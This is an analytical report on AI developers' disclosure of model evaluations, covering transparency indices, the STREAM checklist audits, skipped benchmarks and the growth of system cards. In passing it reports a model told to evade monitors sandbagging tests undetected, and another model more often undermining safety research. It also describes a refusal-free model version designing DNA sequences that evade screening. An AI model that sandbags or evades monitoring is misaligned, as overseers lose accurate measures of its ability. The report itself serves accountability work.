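The rest of the drop comes from companies joining and leaving. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Five companies from the 2024 edition were no longer included, and the 2024 average implies that they had averaged between 61 and 66. Replacing high scorers with low scorers lowers the average even if no company changes what it publishes. The four newcomers are secretive by this measure, but they have no 2024 scores for comparison, so their results aren't evidence that any company became more secretive.

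Even the 5 or 6 points that remain are hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the indicators. Of the 100, only 9 stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the list was incomplete, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. An evaluation now needs published code and prompts to count as reproducible. Other indicators became easier. A company only has to name its five largest data sources, and it can sometimes earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing figure. Wan and colleagues do not estimate the net effect.

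The 2024 score is also a poor baseline for how much launch documents disclose. That year's reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The companies made this information public in answer to a questionnaire, not in system cards or technical reports. If each of those indicators had earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, almost exactly the 2025 figure. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new information supplied about half of all points.

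According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Companies that wrote their own reports had an average score of 54, compared with 25 for the others. Part of that gap exists because only the company can add unpublished facts, and part because secretive companies are less likely to take part. The gap was narrower on six indicators where the evidence had to be public already, with averages of 4.6 and 3.5 points.

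Mistral shows how these effects combine. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its flagship also changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to Medium 3, which Mistral kept on its own servers. Mistral probably did become more secretive, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 37-point drop to that.

There is no general decline over the longer period. The average score of the six companies that appear in all three editions rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Among the leading frontier developers, Anthropic gained 10 points over those two years, Google gained 1 and OpenAI lost 13. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI titled its announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which is fair for OpenAI and Meta but too sweeping for the industry.

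### Information that companies stopped disclosing

Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that disclosed information one year but not the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and that the training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures for its new model.

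Wan and colleagues found similar gaps at larger companies. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't disclose a provider in 2025. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its rules, and when it warns, suspends or bans them. It disclosed much less about this in the o3 card. Meta, which published no technical report for Llama 4, also stopped describing which model behaviors it restricts.

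Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Meta said in 2024 that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it lost the point because it didn't give the number of chips, but it did disclose 7.38 million chip-hours on the newer H100. Chip-hours are arguably more useful because they let a reader estimate the total computing power that went into the model.

The companies' reasons for withholding information resemble those OpenAI gave for GPT-4. Anthropic's entry repeats the same sentence for 27 indicators, describing the information as proprietary. Google argues that exact compute figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers believed to use the most compute disclose the least about it. We would expect that pattern if companies were hiding capabilities or if they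 were protecting their most expensive trade secrets, and the index can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

### Reporting on bias and environmental cost

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in what developers published with each model, rather than in their answers to questionnaires. They covered 186 reports that developers released alongside models between 2018 and 2025, plus 248 sources from after release, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. They checked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

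The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant the report contained nothing on the subject, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as a remark that the model can be biased. A 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result properly. For environmental and financial cost, the researchers adapted the scale to count details such as the hardware used.

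Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64. This comparison is unfair to the developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on these seven subjects, so almost every one had something to report. They included developers' launch reports whether or not they covered a subject, and gave a report 0 for any subject it did not cover.

Comparing each developer with its own past is more informative. Meta published detailed bias results with its early models OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. The next table pools all developers, using Reuel and colleagues' published quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

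| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply, while reporting on sensitive content fell only slightly. The pooled figures cover different developers each year, which may again explain some of the change. Bias reporting recovered late in the period, averaging 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since early 2023, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

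Reuel and colleagues also asked developers why they leave things out, which the transparency index can't show. They interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One company employee said that in the current political climate bias is "something we downplay". Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". A third reason was that some subjects, particularly labor conditions, lack good tests.

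Ten interviews are a small sample, but they are direct evidence that some developers deliberately leave out results. However, the interviewees described concerns about bad publicity. Omitting carbon emissions to avoid criticism is quite different from concealing that a model is better at hacking than outsiders realize.

### Benchmarks that developers report and skip

Developers are much keener to publish capability results, which help them sell a model, than results on safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted the benchmark results that developers had reported for seven well-known models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On nine capability benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the software test SWE-bench Verified, they had reported 36 of the 63 possible results. On nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and truthfulness,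 they had reported 5 of 63. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

Two of the rarely reported benchmarks directly concern dangerous capabilities. Cybench measures how well a model can hack, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The missing scores may at first seem to suggest that developers are withholding information about these capabilities.

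The blanks in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because the count covers only these particular benchmarks. Stanford HAI points out that developers also run their own safety tests but don't report them in a form that outsiders can compare. For example, Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own 48 hacking challenges would not fill any of the blanks. A developer could publish a hundred pages on hacking and weapons and still score zero. The blanks show that readers can't easily compare one company's model with another's, which is a problem, but they don't show how much any company has told the public about its own model.

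One of the main findings in the same edition of the AI Index is that AI companies became less transparent in 2025. That finding is based on the fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 58 to about 40, so it is not an independent measurement.

### Scores assigned by language models

*AI Transparency Atlas*, the study by Mamirov and colleagues that found 947 different section names in AI documentation, also describes an attempt to automate the scoring. The system searches the web for documentation on a model and passes what it finds to three language models. Each language model labels an item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

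The Atlas weights its categories very differently from the Stanford index. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the total, severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks another 20%, and training data 15%. In principle, this makes the Atlas more relevant to dangerous capabilities.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers fell below 60%. The largest losses came from missing information about deceptive behavior, which cost the 50 models 148 points in total. Since that item is worth 4 points per model, they lost 74% of what they could have earned. Tests for deception matter here because a model that deceives its testers might also hide what it can do.

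It is hard to know how far to trust these scores. Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human readers' judgments, and a language model may mislabel a confident paragraph as a detailed one. xAI's result is another reason for caution, since the company scored about 80% here but 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index, where it tied for last place.

Timing and weighting explain some of that difference. The Stanford researchers scored Grok 3, while the Atlas appeared after xAI had published a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. That card concentrates on refusals, attacks and dangerous uses, which the Atlas weights heavily. But Reuel and colleagues gave xAI zero on all seven of their subjects, across three models. The same company can look like one of the most open or most closed developers depending on the questions asked, so it makes little sense to call a developer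 "transparent" without specifying what it is transparent about.

### Why the totals say little about hidden capability

In the 2025 Stanford index, 70 of the 100 indicators cover the inputs to a model or what happens after its release. Only nine directly cover the results of capability and risk evaluations or the methods behind them. These include whether the company published its evaluations at release, whether outsiders could repeat them, and who else tested the model.

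The overall ranking is a poor guide to how companies scored on those nine indicators. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 in total and OpenAI scored 35, yet each earned four of the nine points. Google scored higher than OpenAI overall but earned only two. If OpenAI withdrew every capability and risk disclosure that had earned it a point, its total would fall by 4, to 31. If it instead described its training data in full, its total could rise by 19, but readers would learn nothing more about what its models can do.

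High totals mostly reflect what kind of customers a company has. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model. IBM's record score of 95 was for Granite 3.3. IBM said that one model in the Granite family cost about $10 million. It advertises these models as trustworthy and had good commercial reasons to be open about them.

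The index also scores only released models, and none of its indicators covers whether a developer has a stronger model that it has not released. The closest indicator covers whether a company discloses a roadmap of future models and products, and nine of the 13 companies earned that point. Two others could offer indirect clues. They cover how much compute a company used for research as well as for the final training run, and how it divides compute among its teams. A company that uses far more compute than its public models seem to need is probably building something else. But only IBM and Writer disclosed their research compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for compute.

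The other counts have similar gaps. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by outside testers such as METR because those tests covered subjects outside the study's scope, like biosecurity. The AI Index records whether a result exists, not whether the developer made a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. Reporting standards such as STREAM address the separate question of whether readers can check the published results.

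The Stanford index shows roughly how many companies publish each kind of result. Twelve of the 13 companies, all except Midjourney, published capability results in 2025. Only four published risk results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This is a reason to suspect that published scores are too high, since a model may have seen the questions in training, whereas a hidden capability would make them too low.

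These figures are shares of companies. Judging whether a company is hiding capabilities requires knowing what share of its own results it publishes, which none of these studies could measure because nobody outside a company knows how many tests it ran. A developer that ran ten tests and published all ten would score the same as one that ran fifty and published the ten least alarming results. Telling them apart would require an auditor with access to their internal records.

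## Audits of whether published evaluation results can be checked

The Stanford index and similar counts record whether a developer published a result. To use that result, a reader also has to know how the developer obtained it and what to compare it with. Several groups of researchers have checked launch documents, test by test, for this information. Most looked at biological and chemical weapons, where there is somewhat more agreement than in other fields about how much ability would be dangerous.

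### The STREAM checklist

STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is the most detailed tool for such an audit. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks. It excludes experiments that measure how much a model helps people, and open-ended attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

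| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts and tools |
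| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

A report that meets only the minimum requirement for a criterion partly meets that criterion and earns half a point. A report that also contains all or most of the remaining details fully meets the criterion and earns one point. A report that misses the minimum earns no points.

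Under one criterion, the developer must at least state whether a score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence for or against the ability, justify them, and state whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level skill.

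Only information in the document itself counts. For example, a developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's paper. This is strict, but few readers will look up a separate paper for every test.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are or how safe the model is. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, but readers would then have enough information to see that the test was useless.

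### Results for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three launch reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have tailored them to it. All three auditors had helped to write the checklist.

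For most tests, two of the three reviewers scored the report independently, and then all three settled any differences. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment. They counted each set of alternative criteria as one, since a developer that used human graders has no automatic grader to describe. This reduced the 28 criteria to 23.

Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully, and did not meet the other 7 even partly. The total of 16 combines the best reporting from every test in all three documents, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Reporting also varied within OpenAI's document, where another test for o3 met only 8 of 22.

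None of the developers gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the questions call for simple facts or for planning and reasoning, so they don't know how worrying a high score would be.

Google also left out human scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six biology and chemistry tests, which suggested that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model because the humans took a harder version of the test. Even so, the expert scores suggest that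 the model does about as well as experts or better on these tests, which readers couldn't learn from Google's comparison. Google probably wasn't hiding anything, since the expert scores were already public. On one test it also gave margins of error that the other two developers omitted.

Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to score. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows this gap in a table comparing eight developers. Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help with chemical or biological attacks but described neither the scope nor the methods. The institute found no mention of any such test for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

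The same table cites a model card for Grok 4 that named its four biology and chemistry benchmarks and gave scores. The card's file name includes the date 20 August 2025. If xAI published it that day, TIME was wrong to report on 29 August that the model had no safety report.

Reed and colleagues called for more STREAM audits, but nobody appears to have published one since. Their results cover only one season, so they can't show whether reporting got better or worse. The auditors had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

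### The Virology Capabilities Test

One test in the audit, the Virology Capabilities Test, shows how a developer can accidentally understate a model's ability. It was developed by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests models for AI companies, and has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, mostly about why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025).

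OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the virology test with a single correct answer per question. o3 scored 59% on it, the same as the older o1. A reader of the o3 report would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must find all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, the newer model, o3, scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a relative improvement of about a quarter. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models had reached the ceiling of the easier version. In that version, a model gets full credit for recognizing one correct statement, so knowing about the others earns no extra points. OpenAI had also used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

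There is no sign that OpenAI did this on purpose. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report had come out. On a different biology test, OpenAI replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions, which made the test harder, and explained the change clearly. It also warned that its models would soon be able to give beginners significant help in making biological threats that are already known, which a company trying to play down its models' biological skills would be unlikely to have written.

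The two formats can still mislead anyone comparing models over time. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and measured 52.0%, above every human expert who had taken the test. That is a gain of 8 points over o3's 44% on the harder format, but it looks like a drop of 7 points in a year when compared with the 59% in the o3 report.

Refusals can distort a score even more. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so it scores below 10% if refusals count as failures. If refusals are left out, it scores higher than GPT-5.5. Neither figure is a fair measure of Opus 4's knowledge, since the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

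Which version of the model is tested matters for the same reason. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model designs genetic sequences that get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA. The version OpenAI intended to launch refused the task outright. A version without trained refusals set a new record, although its method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. A developer that tested only the launch version could truthfully report that the model gave no help, but readers would not learn what it could do if somebody got around its safeguards.

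### Whether the results support the conclusions

A developer can report all its scores without explaining why they show that the model is safe. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often published strong results and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but left out the reasoning that connected the two.

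His example from OpenAI is o3, which did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "high" risk level but did not state what score would have reached that level. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous biological capabilities without comparing the model with people. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

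Stein-Perlman found the same problem in hacking tests. OpenAI's deep research tool solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI did not explain what result would have worried the company. Anthropic treated performance on a group of three simulated networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. For Opus 4, it reported only that the model did "generally" better on them than its predecessor, which had already passed two of the three.

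His second complaint is about poor elicitation. He gives several cases in which other testers, or a different way of scoring, produced much higher results:

- On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
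- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills. It later rescored the test to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

The number of attempts matters because a user can try again or choose the best of several answers. If a model solves a task on 10% of tries, and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer could accurately report either 10% or 65%. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably improve a great deal with little effort. It later gave its models one attempt at AI research tasks.

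Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and admits that the public documents don't allow a systematic analysis. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The cases show that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens or whether the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman believes that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking skills, even though Meta's tests failed to show this.

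In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological risk tests for the research group Epoch AI. They thought a model that does badly on a biology benchmark probably adds little risk, but that a good result is hard to interpret. Making a biological weapon also takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which multiple-choice questions don't test. They concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that a model could help an amateur build such a weapon, but that nobody could rule it out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

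If Ho and Berg are right, OpenAI could have had good reasons for releasing o3 despite its expert-level scores. But then it should have explained them, as Ho, Berg and Stein-Perlman all agree.

Benchmarks were also the easiest of these tests to understand. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and Ho and Berg could learn very little about most of the others. In one trial, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. A score of 125% is impossible if the scale ends at 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

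Ho and Berg also noticed that the biological risk section of the o3 report looked much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's message was nevertheless more alarming, as it openly warned that its models were close to reaching the high-risk level. It later treated GPT-5 as "high" in biology and chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute's table. The shorter section, which suspicious readers might take as a sign of withheld capabilities, therefore came with a more serious warning about them.

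### Details that could help attackers

Developers can make a serious argument that publishing some of the details these audits found missing could be dangerous. A full description of a biological weapons evaluation might reveal which steps are hardest and how to get a model to help with them. Elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable.

McCaslin and colleagues accept this point. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for omitting hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. The developer can also black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, also recommends publishing one example question with the hazardous parts removed.

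The risk of helping attackers could explain why developers withhold prompts and questions. It does not explain why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores, or why none of the three developers in the STREAM audit stated what results would have changed its conclusion. A sentence such as "a score below 60% would rule this out" would give an attacker almost no help. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies leave out such rules because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together and find it hard to set rules in advance. Weighing the evidence together is a reasonable way to make a difficult judgment, but it also leaves a company free to explain away a bad result.

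Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a paper addressed to one of the main AI research conferences. The rule would let researchers show hazardous material to reviewers in confidence. If even that were impossible, they could still describe their work but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Secrecy usually carries no such penalty today. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so it would not cover system cards, which developers publish themselves.

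Outside testers can also publish their own results. SecureBio follows a standard under which developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot remove unfavorable findings. It published one such finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio's public dashboard also has scores for models from nine companies, which partly addresses Ho and Berg's complaint that readers rarely know how one company's model does on another's tests. But SecureBio depends on developers for early access, and it had the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for only a week.

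### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card and other audits from 2026

By 2026 some cards had become far longer, but outsiders still could not check many of the results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't select. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Simula judged Anthropic more open than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about whether test questions had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details of such leaks.

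Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported worsening results quietly in the card, under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its own behavior. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

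Both descriptions may be accurate. Anthropic's summary combines many kinds of behavior, and the average can stay level while one kind gets much worse. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, and a sevenfold increase from 0.1% to 0.7% would be less alarming than one from 10% to 70%. Still, a customer who read only the announcement would not have known that anything had become worse. Because these findings concern the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, they are evidence of flattering presentation, not of a hidden ability.

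Another of Simula's findings is closer to a hidden ability. Anthropic had added a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. This seems to be the measure that the system card calls safeguards on "frontier LLM development". Anthropic later revised the card to say that such requests go to an older Opus model. Under the original arrangement, a user or outside tester could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best effort. This is a clear case of a developer secretly withholding capability from users, although Anthropic had described the practice in its own system card, where Simula found it.

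Even safeguards that Anthropic announced, such as having Fable 5 hand flagged requests to a weaker model, made testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find out which model had answered. Most testers used the API, where a flagged question produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8, but neither choice measured what Fable 5 could do.

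The problem extends beyond dangerous capabilities. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on all kinds of benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. The outside testers' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may have been published, because the researchers gathered the data partly with automatic tools that could miss a setting mentioned in a long document.

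Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the 181 cases where several organizations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Another tester might therefore get a noticeably different score from the developer's, either higher or lower.

Methods for reporting these tests are still unsettled. In August 2026, a working group at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was developing shared practices for biological evaluations.

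Longer documents won't solve this problem by themselves, and good reporting need not take much space. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for STREAM and found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. For o3, a one-sentence warning that the easier format might be hiding progress would have helped readers a great deal. Without such a warning, even a long document can understate what a model can do.

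## Longer system cards since 2025 and the laws that require launch reports

Anthropic's system cards more than doubled in length between September 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's were shorter but grew during 2026, while Google kept to brief model cards and released models more often. Whether launch documents are getting thinner therefore depends on the developer. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so publishing one is now weaker evidence of a company's openness.

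### Page counts by developer

Most of the page counts for Anthropic's system cards come from reviewers. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that model's card a "150 page book". *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) lists the next card at 212 pages, and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* lists the one after that at 232. The figures for OpenAI come from the page numbers in its own documents.

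| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6, August updates | August 2026 | At least 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | More than 200 |
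| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At least 71 |

Page counts are a rough measure of length, since a single chart can fill a page. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) instead counted words, finding about 476,000 across 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and the GPT-6 Astra card was OpenAI's longest. The average for all 22 documents was at most about 21,600 words, so the model cards must have been much shorter on average.

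Campsie and colleagues also describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published less detailed cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in 2025, so it too was moving toward more disclosure.

### What the extra pages contain

Anthropic and OpenAI differ less in how much they report on dangerous capabilities than their page totals suggest. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 card has 39 pages on these tests, with 14 on hacking and 25 on the others under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has about 33 pages on the equivalent tests, split evenly among biology and chemistry, hacking, and the ability to improve AI systems.

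Most of the gap comes from alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 has 65 pages on it, including 26 on attempts to study the model's internal workings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has about 17, which explains 48 of the 67 pages by which the two cards differ. Another nine are about model welfare, which has no section in OpenAI's card. The cards therefore differ much less in their coverage of what a model can do than their total lengths imply, with 33 pages from OpenAI and 39 from Anthropic, although OpenAI's pages cover three models and Anthropic's only one.

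Mowshowitz is harsher about OpenAI. In *GPT-5.6*, he called the preview version of the company's system card "a light read" by his standards and wrote that it lacked many things he was used to finding in Anthropic's cards.

OpenAI's next major card was longer. The section on severe risks begins on page 32 of GPT-5.6's card and on page 71 of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). Much of the growth is in the coverage of monitorability, meaning how well people can detect bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. That subject took up about seven pages for GPT-5.6 and about 28 for Astra, according to the card's contents list.

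In those pages, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the earlier three. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught. OpenAI said its findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Undetected underperformance of this kind can make reported results understate a model's ability without the developer knowing. The longer card therefore gives readers more information about Astra, including a reason to trust its scores a little less.

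The longer Anthropic cards also contain alarming capability results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes an exercise in which pairs of biologists used Mythos 5 to write research plans. Graders estimated the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the pairs finished in 16 hours. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than every team of specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest signal from any single test that the model might help people create new kinds of biological weapons. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for that capability, but conceded the decision was close.

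A company could try to hide an awkward fact in 319 pages, and even Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards for specialists, admits to skipping parts. But in the best-documented attempt to disclose something quietly, users soon noticed. Anthropic disclosed in the card the hidden safeguard that Simula criticized, which weakened some of Fable 5's answers. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry reaction from users, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Those users had a personal reason to care, though, and a low score on an obscure biology test would probably attract less attention.

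### Google's model cards and the missing Gemini 3.5 report

Google's launch documents are short by design. Mowshowitz contrasted the Opus 4.5 card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. In that overview, Google named tests and said it had learned from them but did not give the results. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had also done this in several places.

In July 2026, Andy Jones compared developers' launch reports and found 77 pages for GPT-5.6 but no comparable report for Gemini 3.5. However, Google DeepMind lists a model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash whose latest version is dated 19 May 2026, so the card must already have been online when Jones looked.

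The two facts are compatible because Google had published one of its short model cards, but not a long report on safety testing like the system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google did release documentation for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it told the public much less about its testing than its two main rivals did.

Jones's count of 77 pages for GPT-5.6 also differs from the launch card's 80. He probably counted an earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which came out on 26 June when only a small group of partners could use the model. OpenAI announced the preview that day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and promised a fuller set of evaluation results at the broad release. The launch card followed on 9 July.

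Google's frequent releases help explain why its cards are short. By late November 2026, its index included 16 Gemini cards dated that year. Between Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and Gemini 4 Argon in October, it published a card for a new main model about every 37 days. Writing 200 pages each time would require a large permanent staff. Short cards are convenient at that pace but not necessary, since Anthropic has published long ones about as often.

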